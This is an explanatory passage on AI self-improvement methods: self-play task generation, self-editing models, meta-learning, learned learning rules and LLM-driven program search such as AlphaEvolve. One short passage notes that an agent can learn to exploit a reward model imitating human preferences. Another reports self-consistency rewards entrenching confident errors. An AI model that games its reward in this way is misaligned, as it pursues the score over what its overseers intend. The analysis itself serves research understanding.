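With eight attempts, the proposer's expected reward is 0.07 for a task the solver gets right 1% of the time, 0.50 for one it gets right half the time and 0.10 for one it gets right 90% of the time. The reward peaks at 0.65, when the solver's success rate is about 26%. Once training has raised the success rate on such a task from 26% to 90%, the proposer can get a much higher reward by writing a harder one. This incentive raises the difficulty as the solver improves, as an equally strong opponent does in chess.

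Zhao and colleagues began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised the score of a 7-billion-weight model specialised in code from 23.9 to 39.1 on a set of mathematics benchmarks and from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming benchmarks. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model of the same size trained on problems selected by people. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points for 3 billion weights, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion.

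"Zero data" refers only to this stage of training. The model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code, and people chose the kinds of task, the checks and the reward formula. The model also had only one attempt at each benchmark problem, so the scores can't show whether it gained new abilities or only became more reliable. Training the proposer as well as the solver added little. A general-purpose model with 7 billion weights went from 39.8 to 46.8 with the full method, and reached 45.4 when only the solver was trained.

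Several later systems keep the two roles but change the source of the tasks or the answers. R-Zero (2025) trains two separate copies of a model and rewards the proposer when the solver's answers disagree. According to *SPADE* (2026), R-Zero stops improving after a few rounds, while PasoDoble gets further by drawing its problems from a store of existing knowledge. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes an optimisation problem in words, together with a mathematical version and working code. The solver sees only the words and has to reconstruct the rest. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies the idea to long tasks made up of subtasks, and its proposer has to combine subtasks into longer sequences as the solver improves. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role.

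### SEAL: a model that writes its own training material

Absolute Zero generates problems, but its designers decide how the model learns from them. In SEAL, the system that Zweiger and colleagues built, the model has some control over this too. It receives new material and writes a "self-edit", which contains training data and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. An inner loop then fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, which means training it briefly on a small set of examples:

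$$\theta' = \text{SFT}(\theta, \text{SE})$$

Here SE is the self-edit and SFT is supervised fine-tuning. An outer loop tests the updated model $\theta'$ and rewards self-edits that improved its performance. The training method resembles STaR's in that the model trains only on the self-edits that worked. Zweiger and colleagues also tried GRPO and PPO, but training was unstable.

In the main experiment, a 7-billion-weight model read short passages and wrote down their implications. After fine-tuning on these notes, it had to answer questions without seeing the passage. The researchers tested it on one passage at a time, and also after training on 200 passages together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

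| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's notes, after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The 0.7-point lead over GPT-4.1's notes on single passages could easily be chance, since the test had 974 questions. The lead is larger with 200 passages, but most of the gain there came from writing notes at all, while reinforcement learning added 2.8 points.

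The other experiment used puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning in which a few examples illustrate a hidden rule. A 1-billion-weight model chose from a menu of ways to vary the examples and set its own learning rate and number of training passes. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, against 20% before reinforcement learning and 0% without any fine-tuning. Settings chosen by people reached 100%. The experiment used only eight puzzles, all selected because the model could solve them with the right settings, so the results measure how well the model chose settings and are weak evidence of its general ability at such puzzles.

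The method requires a lot of computation because scoring each self-edit means fine-tuning and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round on 50 passages involved 750 of these trials and took about six hours on two high-end processors. Scoring also relies on questions and answers supplied with each passage, though Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has the passage in view.

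To test whether the model could keep learning, the researchers also applied eight self-edits in a row and retested it on the earlier passages after each one. Its accuracy on those passages declined gradually but didn't collapse. The reward had counted only what each edit added, so nothing in training discouraged edits that overwrote older knowledge. The researchers propose penalising such losses or restricting updates so that they interfere less with existing knowledge.

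### Schaul's conditions for a closed system

All of these systems get something from outside, even if it is only a Python interpreter. Schaul considers the extreme case of a closed system, which receives nothing from outside once it is running. An outside observer judges whether the agent is improving but can't send that judgement into the system, so the agent has to learn from an internal substitute, such as a reward function or a critic.

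Schaul argues that such an agent can master any ability if it meets three conditions. Its feedback has to be informative and stay in line with what the observer wants, because reinforcement learning can use good feedback to correct an agent's behaviour but can't correct the feedback itself. Its experience has to be broad enough to cover everything the observer cares about. And it needs enough memory and computation, which Schaul calls capacity. Schaul regards capacity as a temporary obstacle, assuming that computers keep improving, and the other two conditions as limits in principle.

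Mathematics comes closest to meeting the conditions. Schaul imagines a system that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. The system contains a proof checker and a list of theorems and conjectures, and it earns a point for each new proof. It can also invent intermediate results to help it reach harder ones. The checker prevents false proofs from counting, however long the system runs.

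Schaul thought that no training method in use in 2024 gave good enough feedback for language in general. Human preferences match what people want but have to come from outside the system, and an agent can learn to exploit a reward model trained to imitate them. He proposed replacing one universal critic with many narrow "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with its own scoring rule. Another critic would still have to judge correctly which games are worth playing, though this may be easier than judging every answer.

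### Loops that confirm their own errors

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested the feedback condition directly. They built a proposer-solver loop like Absolute Zero's, in which the solver predicts what a Python program will print, and varied both the rewards and the check on new tasks. The solver's reward was based on the program's real output in some runs and only on agreement among the solver's own answers in others. To measure agreement, they had the solver answer each question 16 times and rewarded each answer by the share of the 16 that matched it. If 12 attempts give the same wrong answer and 4 give the right one, each wrong answer scores 0.75 and each right one 0.25, so training makes the mistake more common.

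The check admitted a task only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. With this check, accuracy rose from about 14% to 71% when rewards used the real output, and reached 67% when rewards used only agreement. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward the researchers tried. Within about 200 steps, the solvers rewarded for agreement were giving nearly unanimous answers that were almost always wrong. At that point every attempt earns the same reward, so training can't correct the mistake.

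Rewards based on real outputs failed for a different reason. The proposer filled the training set with programs whose output varied from run to run, so there was no stable answer to learn. When Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small language where every program has only one output, solvers rewarded for matching real outputs stayed close to their starting accuracy, while those rewarded for agreement still got worse.

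When the check passed just 5% of the tasks it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test questions didn't fall until the check passed a much larger share of these tasks, so a team that watched only those tests would have noticed the distorted reward late.

These results support Schaul's emphasis on feedback, but also show that a modest outside check can be enough. The check identified only which questions had a stable answer, not which answers were right. Stability is easy to establish for a program but much harder for an essay. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that rewards based on a model's own confidence favour the mistakes it is most confident about. They also describe an experiment in which models criticised their own work for ten rounds. The amount that changed from round to round fell by 55%, but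 a single outside check in the third round increased it again.

### Model collapse and loss of variety

A system can also fail because its experience becomes too narrow. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose the rarer parts of the original data and degenerate, which is called model collapse. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 in the original data concerns an unusual subject. A sample of 1,000 sentences will miss the subject with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. A model that learns only from that sample can't reproduce the subject, so the subject is also missing from the data for every later model.

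The usual answer is to mix real data back in at each stage, which gives rare subjects a chance to return. Filtering also helps, because the checked answers that STaR and Absolute Zero train on carry information that unfiltered output lacks, but it doesn't bring back anything the model has stopped producing. Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops do degrade, but that practical systems don't need to be purely closed. One formal argument about the limits of self-training supports the first of these conclusions. Nobody has yet established how much outside data is enough.

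Loops that generate their own tasks can also lose variety in those tasks. Once a proposer finds one kind of problem with the right difficulty, little pushes it to produce others, so the solver improves only on a narrow range. Pu and colleagues found that even in the stable runs, progress levelled off because the proposer ran out of new problems. Showing the proposer earlier tasks and asking for something different helps somewhat. When Zhao and colleagues removed this step from Absolute Zero, the model's mathematics score fell by about 5 points. PasoDoble's store of knowledge is a stronger remedy because it brings in subjects that the proposer might never have come up with.

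### What has to come from outside

Cowsik and colleagues tested how much a model can learn without real data. They started two small networks from random weights. A generator wrote short programs in a very simple programming language, and a learner tried to predict the byte sequences they produced. The researchers rewarded the generator for programs that pushed the learner's weights further in the direction they had recently been moving, which they took as a sign that the learner was building on something it could learn. Rewarding difficulty would have failed, because random bytes are the hardest to predict and teach nothing.

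During training, the learner got steadily better at predicting real text, images, music and speech, although its weights were never trained on any of them. Choosing programs at random from a fixed distribution worked much less well. The generator had found the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, whereas random choice would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. The models had fewer than 25 million weights. The researchers used some real text and DNA to choose the training settings, so the system wasn't entirely isolated from real data.

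To explain the result, Cowsik and colleagues propose that a model's prediction error $L$ depends on two kinds of information:

$$L = E + a N^{-\alpha} + b D_c^{-\beta} + c D_u^{-\gamma}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the model and $E$ is the error that would remain in any case. $D_u$ is the amount of universal structure the model has learned from, such as repetition and nesting, which occur in many kinds of data. $D_c$ is the amount of information about the particular world that produced the data, such as the names of cities or the boiling points of liquids. The other letters are constants. Self-play can increase $D_u$ as long as computation is available, but it doesn't change $D_c$, so the third term sets a minimum error that more self-play can't reduce. This limit matters less in mathematics and programming, where, as in Go, much of what there is to learn follows from fixed rules.

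## Learning how to learn

Self-play can supply new problems, but the formula that turns results into weight changes usually stays as its designers wrote it. Meta-learning improves this formula, or any other part of how a system learns. It needs an inner loop that learns a task and an outer loop that runs the inner loop on many tasks and adjusts how it learns. SEAL has this structure, since its inner loop fine-tunes a model on a self-edit and its outer loop rewards the self-edits that helped.

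### The inner and outer updates

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a method from 2017, adjusts only the weights from which learning starts. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give its two updates in essentially this form:

$$\text{inner:}\quad \theta_i' = \varphi - \alpha \nabla_\varphi L_i(\varphi;\, D_i^{\text{train}})$$

$$\text{outer:}\quad \varphi \leftarrow \varphi - \beta \nabla_\varphi \sum_i L_i(\theta_i';\, D_i^{\text{test}})$$

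Here $\varphi$ is the shared starting point, $L_i$ is the loss (the error) on task $i$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the step sizes. The inner update is ordinary learning, which lowers the loss on a task's training data. The outer update lowers the loss that remains after the inner update, measured on data not used in the inner update. It therefore moves $\varphi$ toward a starting point from which a little training leads to good performance, even if performance before that training is poor.

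A model with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose one task has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$, which is lowest at 0, and another has the steeper loss $4.5(\theta - 10)^2$, which is lowest at 10. Ordinary training on both together settles at 9, near the steep task's optimum. But if the model takes one inner step of size 0.1 on each task separately, the best starting point is 1. One step from there leads to 9.1 on the steep task and 0.9 on the shallow one, for a combined loss of 4.05. Starting from 9, the combined loss after one step is 32.85, because the step on the shallow task moves the weight only to 8.1.

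In reinforcement learning, the loss is the negative of the average return. Hoppmann and Scholz give the example of a racing game where some tracks are more slippery than others. In the inner loop, the driver practises for a few laps on one track, and the outer loop improves what the driver starts with on every track. If the practice tracks are too alike, the driver can meta-overfit, learning quickly on those tracks but slowly on new ones.

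### Adapting while the weights stay fixed

The inner loop can also run inside a network whose weights don't change. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, used a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next. Along with each observation, the network receives its last action and the reward for it. It makes several attempts at one task, a series known as an episode, and keeps its internal state from attempt to attempt. The state resets before the next task. (Duan and colleagues themselves call each attempt an episode and the series a trial.)

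The outer loop is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the weights slowly, over many tasks, to raise the total reward of each episode. Suppose the task is ten pulls on two slot machines, one that always pays 1 and one that never pays. A player who ignores the results collects 5 on average. A player who switches after a loss collects 10 if the first guess is right and 9 if it is wrong, or 9.5 on average. Training reinforces any use of past rewards that raises the total, so the network develops its own learning procedure. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, published the same idea in the same month and pointed out that the learned procedure can be quite different from the algorithm that produced it.

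With ten slot machines and 100 pulls, RL² collected a total reward of 83.5 on average, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method people designed for such problems, and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, RL² collected 438.9, less than the Gittins index's 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, and it did as well as the index, so the network could represent a better strategy than the one the outer loop had found.

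*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes AdA (short for "adaptive agent"), a much larger system of this kind built by DeepMind. AdA moves through a simulated 3D world in which objects combine or disappear according to rules. Some rules are hidden, so it has to experiment. Its memory is a Transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and the single-player version has 353 million weights. It trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks. A curriculum favoured tasks at the limit of its ability, and a smaller, already trained agent guided the first four billion steps. The curriculum worked much better than picking tasks at random, and a plain recurrent network failed to adapt in this world.

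Training episodes had between one and six attempts, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. In tests on 1,000 new tasks, AdA had up to 13 attempts, totaling less than nine minutes. Extra attempts raised its final score on more than 80% of the tasks, and the second attempt helped most. On 30 tasks designed by hand, AdA improved about as fast per attempt as human players, although the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object to move another, a situation that was extremely rare in AdA's training.

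AdA's memory resets when the episode ends. The agent keeps its general skill at adapting, which is in the weights, but loses everything it found out about the task, so it would have to start again if it met the same task later. Niu and colleagues count changes to a network's hidden state as learning, even if they are only "semi-persistent". In the notation $(\theta, \Sigma)$, though, neither $\theta$ nor $\Sigma$ has changed. Lasting self-improvement would require another step that saves what the agent discovers to its weights or to a stored memory.

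### Searching for learning rules

The procedure inside AdA also cannot be used to train any other network. Some researchers have instead searched for learning rules that can train new systems from scratch.

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) began with empty programs. Each program had three parts, one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from examples. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly copies good programs and changes them at random, filled in these parts using 65 basic mathematical operations. Even for a trivial task, good algorithms can be as rare as one in $10^{12}$, so a single processor core testing 10,000 random programs a second would need about three years to find one. The search nevertheless found neural networks that learn by gradient descent, and then known refinements such as averaging the weights over time. When training had to be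 quick, it found a learning rate that shrinks as training proceeds.

Learned optimisers replace a smaller part of the procedure. An optimiser converts gradients into weight changes, and a learned one does so with a small neural network instead of a formula. The outer loop trains that network across many training runs, which takes a lot of compute. Training VeLO (2022) took 4,000 TPU-months, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI processors for a month. *Celo2* (2026) reports a learned optimiser that outperformed VeLO on large tasks, including training a language model with 1.3 billion weights, after orders of magnitude less outer-loop training.

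### DeepMind's discovered reinforcement learning rule

A rule for reinforcement learning has to determine more than the size of each weight change, because it also sets what the agent should try to predict. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, learned such a rule on toy environments and found that it also worked on Atari video games. Its much larger successor, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) represent the learning rule as a neural network, the meta-network, which starts with random weights. They trained it as follows:

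1. A large population of agents plays, each in its own environment.
2. The meta-network reads an agent's actions, rewards and predictions. It returns targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions.
3. The agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
4. The outer loop measures how well the agents now play, calculates backwards through their updates, and changes the meta-network in the direction that would have made them play better.

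Some of the agents' predictions have no preset meaning, so the meta-network determines what they are for. Several became predictions of upcoming large rewards, or of moments when the agent would be unsure what to do.

The first version, Disco57, was discovered using 57 Atari games. It also worked for training agents on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games not used in its discovery. Adding those to the training set produced Disco103, which the researchers tested on three further games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Across the benchmarks, the discovered rules beat the best existing methods or were competitive with them. Training on more varied games produced stronger rules, and the rules worked for agents much larger than those used in discovery.

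According to Gaspard (2026) in *GREMLIN*, discovering Disco103 took 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. Disco57 needed about 34.2 billion steps of play. That much computation makes sense only if many people reuse the rule. If Disco57 saved each new agent 50 million steps, for example, it would have to train about 680 agents to save as many steps as its discovery used.

Later tests by other researchers gave mixed results. Gaspard used Disco103 to train small agents for 4 million steps on six tasks, and DQN, a method people designed a decade earlier, did better on four of them. In Breakout, DQN averaged 9.2 points and Disco103 1.6, while in Qbert Disco103 scored 874 to DQN's 409. These agents took short lists of numbers as input, whereas DeepMind's learned from images and trained for far longer. The comparison doesn't overturn the original results, but it shows that the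 rule's advantage doesn't carry over to every setting.

In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used Disco103 to train an agent alongside a teammate that was also learning. In short runs of a navigation task, the pair's score rose by 1.07. But when the trained agent played with the teammate's original, untrained version, it did slightly worse than before training, so it hadn't gained skill that carried over to a different partner. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a standard hand-designed method. With unfamiliar partners in the cooking game *Overcooked*, agents trained by Disco103 scored 10.0, while agents trained with MAPPO scored 3.0, down from 18.5 with their usual partners.

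Like self-play, the outer loop needs a supply of suitable tasks. Gaspard tried to generate them automatically by using random neural networks as games. A rule trained on 16 such games taught agents better than its untrained version did on all 26 test games, including six designed by people. DQN still outscored it on most of the 26, including all six designed by people. The rule came from a single discovery run with less than a hundredth of Disco57's experience, so the gap with DQN could come from too little training or from games that are too similar. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, noted a severe lack of comparisons between ways of learning such rules, which makes it hard to tell how much of the computation is necessary.

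### Language models that design training algorithms

A language model can propose a learning rule as code and explain the reasoning behind it, whereas DiscoRL's rule is a neural network that nobody can read as a formula. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang et al., 2026) describes POISE, a system that searches for better versions of GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at the same problem. A scoring formula picks promising algorithms from an archive of earlier ones. Gemini 3 Pro reads their records, proposes a change and writes the code. POISE uses the new algorithm to train a separate model with 1.5 billion weights on 5,000 mathematics problems, then tests that model on six benchmarks. Gemini adds an explanation of the result to the archive.

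POISE tested GRPO and 63 variants, fewer than half of which beat GRPO. The best variant raised a weighted average score from 47.8 to 52.5. It also raised the share of problems solved within 32 attempts on AIME25, a mathematics competition, from 26.7% to 43.3%. AIME25 has 30 problems, so this is a rise from 8 solved to 13. That result has a weight of 0.2 in the average and accounts for about 3.3 of the 4.6 points gained overall. The search also used the same average to choose which algorithms to develop, and the best of 63 candidates will tend to look better than it is.

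It is also unclear which changes helped. One of the main ones, "analytic-variance scaling", divides each advantage by

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{G}\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2 - \bar{r}^{\,2}}$$

This is algebraically the same standard deviation that GRPO already uses, but with a set minimum. Any real gain at that stage must have come from the minimum or from other changes in the same variant, which included a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers. Xia and colleagues attribute the gain to the combination.

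The next change, "validity masking", has a clearer rationale. Suppose half the answers in a group are badly formatted and score −1, and the other half are well formatted but wrong and score 0. The mean is −0.5, so the well-formatted wrong answers count as better than average and training reinforces them. Validity masking gives badly formatted answers a fixed penalty and averages only the well-formatted ones, with a small adjustment that puts wrong answers below the average.

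The archive was useful partly because it kept weak candidates. The best variant descended from one that scored 44.2, well below GRPO. In 11 of 21 rounds, the highest-scoring of the selected algorithms did not lead to the best descendant.

### The loop that stays fixed

A learned rule that trains better agents from the same starting point is an improved learning procedure. Whether it is also self-improvement depends on what the improvement feeds back into. Disco103 trains game-playing agents but has no part in training the next meta-network, which would rely on the same human-designed outer loop. POISE's best algorithm trained the small mathematics model but did not change the weights of Gemini, which made the proposals. Gemini's later proposals could draw on a fuller archive, so the system as a whole did learn from experience. To make the process recursive, researchers could use a discovered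 algorithm to train the next proposer, then check whether it finds better algorithms than the old one on the same budget.

Another idea is to add a third loop that improves the outer loop:

$$\theta \leftarrow U_\varphi(\theta), \qquad \varphi \leftarrow V_\psi(\varphi), \qquad \psi \leftarrow W(\psi)$$

The learning rule $U$ changes the weights $\theta$, the outer loop $V$ changes the rule's settings $\varphi$, and the third loop $W$ changes the outer loop's settings $\psi$. But people still have to write $W$. A fourth loop could improve $W$, but it would also need a designer, and so on without end. Each added loop also multiplies the computing time. If finding a good learning rule takes 1,000 one-hour training runs, and improving the outer loop means repeating that search 1,000 times, the total is a million hours, or about 114 years on one machine.

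Self-referential systems avoid this regress because the procedure that makes changes can also change itself, so it needs no separate level above it. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such programs in 1987, and in 1993 described a neural network that can alter all its own weights, including those that control the alterations. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, applies the idea to agents written as code. Real and colleagues deliberately left self-modification out of AutoML-Zero, whose search method never changes. A self-referential system still starts from a program that something else produced, and it needs an evaluator to determine which changes to keep. A bad change can also damage its ability to make further improvements.

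The second loop has clear benefits, from AdA's adaptation within minutes to DiscoRL's results on unfamiliar games. There is much less evidence that improving the outer loop itself brings further benefits. The RL² experiment suggests that a better outer loop could help, since the network could have held a better strategy than the one its outer loop found. MetaRSI-v1's revised improver did better than the old one, but the AIDE² comparison found no clear difference. Further training can even make a learned rule worse. When Luo and Li trained Disco103's rule further on cooperative tasks, the effect on a new task ranged from a gain of 0.21 to a loss of 0.36, depending on whether the teammates had learned from the games they shared with the agent or from separate ones. In robotics, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* found no study that had isolated a gain from recursion, although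 several systems already have the components needed for such a test.

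## Searching for better programs

AutoML-Zero and POISE both found learning algorithms by program search, which generates many candidate programs, scores them and builds new ones from the best. The same method can work on any problem where a program can express the solution and a computer can score it, such as packing boxes, scheduling jobs or making existing software run faster.

### Genetic programming

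Alan Turing suggested evolving programs in 1950, and from the late 1980s John Koza turned the idea into a field called genetic programming. The search starts with a population of random programs. Each program runs on a set of test cases and receives a score, called its fitness. Selection picks the parents of the next generation, often by drawing a few programs at random and taking the fittest. Mutation replaces a random piece of a parent with new random code, and crossover swaps pieces between two parents. The children go through the same steps until one of them is good enough or time runs out.

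Suppose the goal is a formula that fits the values of $x^2 + x$. One parent is $x \cdot x + 3$ and the other is $7 + x$. If crossover swaps the 3 in the first for the $x$ in the second, one child is $x \cdot x + x$, which fits perfectly, and the other is $7 + 3$, a constant that fits poorly. Selection keeps the first child and drops the second.

By 2010 Koza had listed 77 results competitive with human work. But a population often fills up with variants of one mediocre program, and a very good result usually takes dozens to hundreds of separate runs.

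Genetic improvement applies the same operations to software that already works. It makes small edits to a program, runs the old and new versions on the same inputs, and keeps edits that fix a bug or save time, memory or energy. Matching outputs are good evidence that an edit did no harm, but the two versions may still differ on untested inputs.

### Why random edits usually break code

This Python code is the body of a function that averages a list of numbers called `items`:

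```
total = sum(items)
count = len(items)
return total / count
```

The program has eight places filled by five names (`total`, `sum`, `items`, `count` and `len`). Replacing the name in one place with another of the five gives $8 \times 4 = 32$ possible mutations. The list 2, 4, 9 has an average of 5. Given this list, 28 of the mutated programs crash, and the other four return 1 because they divide a number by itself. For example, changing `sum` to `len` in the first line makes the program divide the length of the list by the length of the list.

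A useful change often needs several correct symbols at once. For example, one way to fix a function that crashes on an empty list is to add the line `if not items: return 0`, which has six symbols. Drawing each symbol at random from a set of 20 would produce that line once in $20^6$, or 64 million, attempts on average, and the line would still have to be inserted in the right place.

Researchers in genetic programming reduce the waste by designing the allowed pieces and mutations by hand. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that this takes knowledge of the particular problem. A language model has learned common patterns from a vast amount of human code, so its edits tend to run and make sense. It can easily suggest the empty-list fix above. Many of its edits are still wrong or no better than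 the original, but the search has to try far fewer edits to find an improvement.

### One procedure, step by step

Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind built FunSearch on this idea. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, introduced in May 2025, follows the same basic procedure:

1. The user provides a starting program and an evaluator, and marks which parts of the program may change. The starting program can be as simple as a function that always returns the same number.
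2. The system scores this program and puts it in an archive.
3. It picks a few good programs from the archive and builds a prompt from them. FunSearch uses two, the worse one first, followed by the empty heading of a third function for the model to fill in. AlphaEvolve can add scores, program output and background material such as equations or research papers.
4. A language model writes a new version. For long programs, AlphaEvolve asks for passages to find in the old code and passages to put in their place.
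5. The evaluator runs the new version. FunSearch discards programs that crash, exceed the time limit or produce invalid output. AlphaEvolve can start with small, easy tests, so that a bad program fails before it has used much computing time.
6. The system stores the program with its scores and goes back to step 3.

As in POISE, the archive grows while the model's weights stay the same. The archive's design involves the same trade-off between exploration and exploitation as reinforcement learning. FunSearch groups together programs that score identically on every test input, and picks group $i$, with score $s_i$, with probability

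$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. At $T = 1$, a group that scores 2 points higher than another is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely to be picked. At $T = 0.5$, it is about 55 times as likely.

FunSearch also divides the archive into separate populations called islands. Every four hours, it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each cleared island from a top program on a surviving island. AlphaEvolve combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, a method that sorts programs into cells by a feature such as length and keeps the best one in each cell. A long program with an unusual approach can then survive even if a short one scores higher.

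The two systems differ mainly in scale, as Novikov and colleagues describe:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time for one test | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Programs the model writes | Millions | Thousands |
| Language model | Small, with no benefit from a larger one | Large, with better results from better models |

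### What the user has to supply

The evaluator is the hardest part to get right. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best when the evaluator is fast and its score shows degrees of improvement. Such a score can get a search started when nearly every early program fails, as partial credit does in reinforcement learning. The evaluator also has to be automatic, so Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments.

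Even experts find it hard to state a problem in this form. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that although the system automated the search, specialists spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. They often discovered a missing constraint only after seeing early results.

### From cap sets to Google's chips

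FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three points in a line. The goal is to find the largest possible set. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points to choose from. The researchers wrote a simple program that adds points in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line. FunSearch evolved only the function that sets the priorities. It found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before, although only 4 of 140 runs succeeded.

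Because the result was a short program, people could read it and learn from it. In a related problem, the researchers noticed that FunSearch's program treated certain coordinates alike, so they searched only solutions with that symmetry, a much smaller set. The original program had raised a lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the restricted search raised it to 2.2202.

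In 2025 Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. It also arranged 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) later extended the tests to a larger set of problems.

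Google has used some of AlphaEvolve's programs, including a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if its processor is idle, and the new rule leaves fewer machines in that state. The rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. Novikov and colleagues preferred it to one trained with reinforcement learning, partly because it is a few lines of code that engineers can read and debug.

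By May 2026 AlphaEvolve was a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), and one of its circuit designs is part of the next generation. In two days, the system found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry, used it to speed up its molecular models about fourfold. Google Cloud offers the system to other businesses, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to computing on data without decrypting it.

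AlphaEvolve's code is closed, but several open-source systems follow the same procedure. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

### How a 23% speedup became a 1% saving

AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models that writes its edits. Training relies on routines called kernels, and one important kernel multiplies large matrices by splitting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule for choosing the tile size, and the evaluator timed each candidate on real chips. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, used half in the search, and kept the other half to check that the rule worked on shapes not used in the search. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's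 total training time by 1%. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system (2025) gave the same figures.

Together the figures show how much of the training run the kernel took up. If a routine accounts for a share $f$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the share of total time saved is

$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

This is a form of Amdahl's law. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 18.7% less time, so a total saving of 1% means $f = 0.01/0.187$, or about 5.3%. If "23% faster" instead means the kernel takes 23% less time, $f$ is $0.01/0.23$, or about 4.3%. Either way, the kernel took up about 5% of the original running time, and the other 95% took as long as before.

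The table shows how much total time a speedup saves if the routine is 5.3% of the run, and how much it would save if the routine were half of it:

| Speed of the routine | Saving if it is 5.3% of the run | Saving if it is 50% of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.23 times as fast | 1.0% | 9.3% |
| 2 times as fast | 2.7% | 25% |
| 10 times as fast | 4.8% | 45% |
| Takes no time at all | 5.3% | 50% |

Even a kernel that took no time would therefore have saved only about 5% of the total time. Each further speedup of the same size would also save less. After the first speedup, the kernel makes up about 4.4% of the shorter run, so a second would save about 0.8%. To keep reducing the total time, the search has to move on to other routines.

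A 1% saving on a training run that costs $100 million would be $1 million. Saving engineers' time may matter more. Tuning such a kernel used to take months according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's announcement, and AlphaEvolve did it in days.

Chen and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve as a system whose discoveries feed back into AI development, and through it Gemini helped speed up its own training. But the faster training produces essentially the same model, just as a compiler that optimises its own code runs faster but produces the same output. Gemini would become better at finding the next speedup only if Google spent the saved time on further training or research.

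### Better search or a better model

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve matter by removing them one at a time. On matrix multiplication, results got worse when they used only a small language model, took background information out of the prompts, or let the system change just one function. Results also got worse when every prompt contained the original program instead of the best programs so far. Both a stronger model and a better search design therefore help, and the search design may be cheaper to improve.

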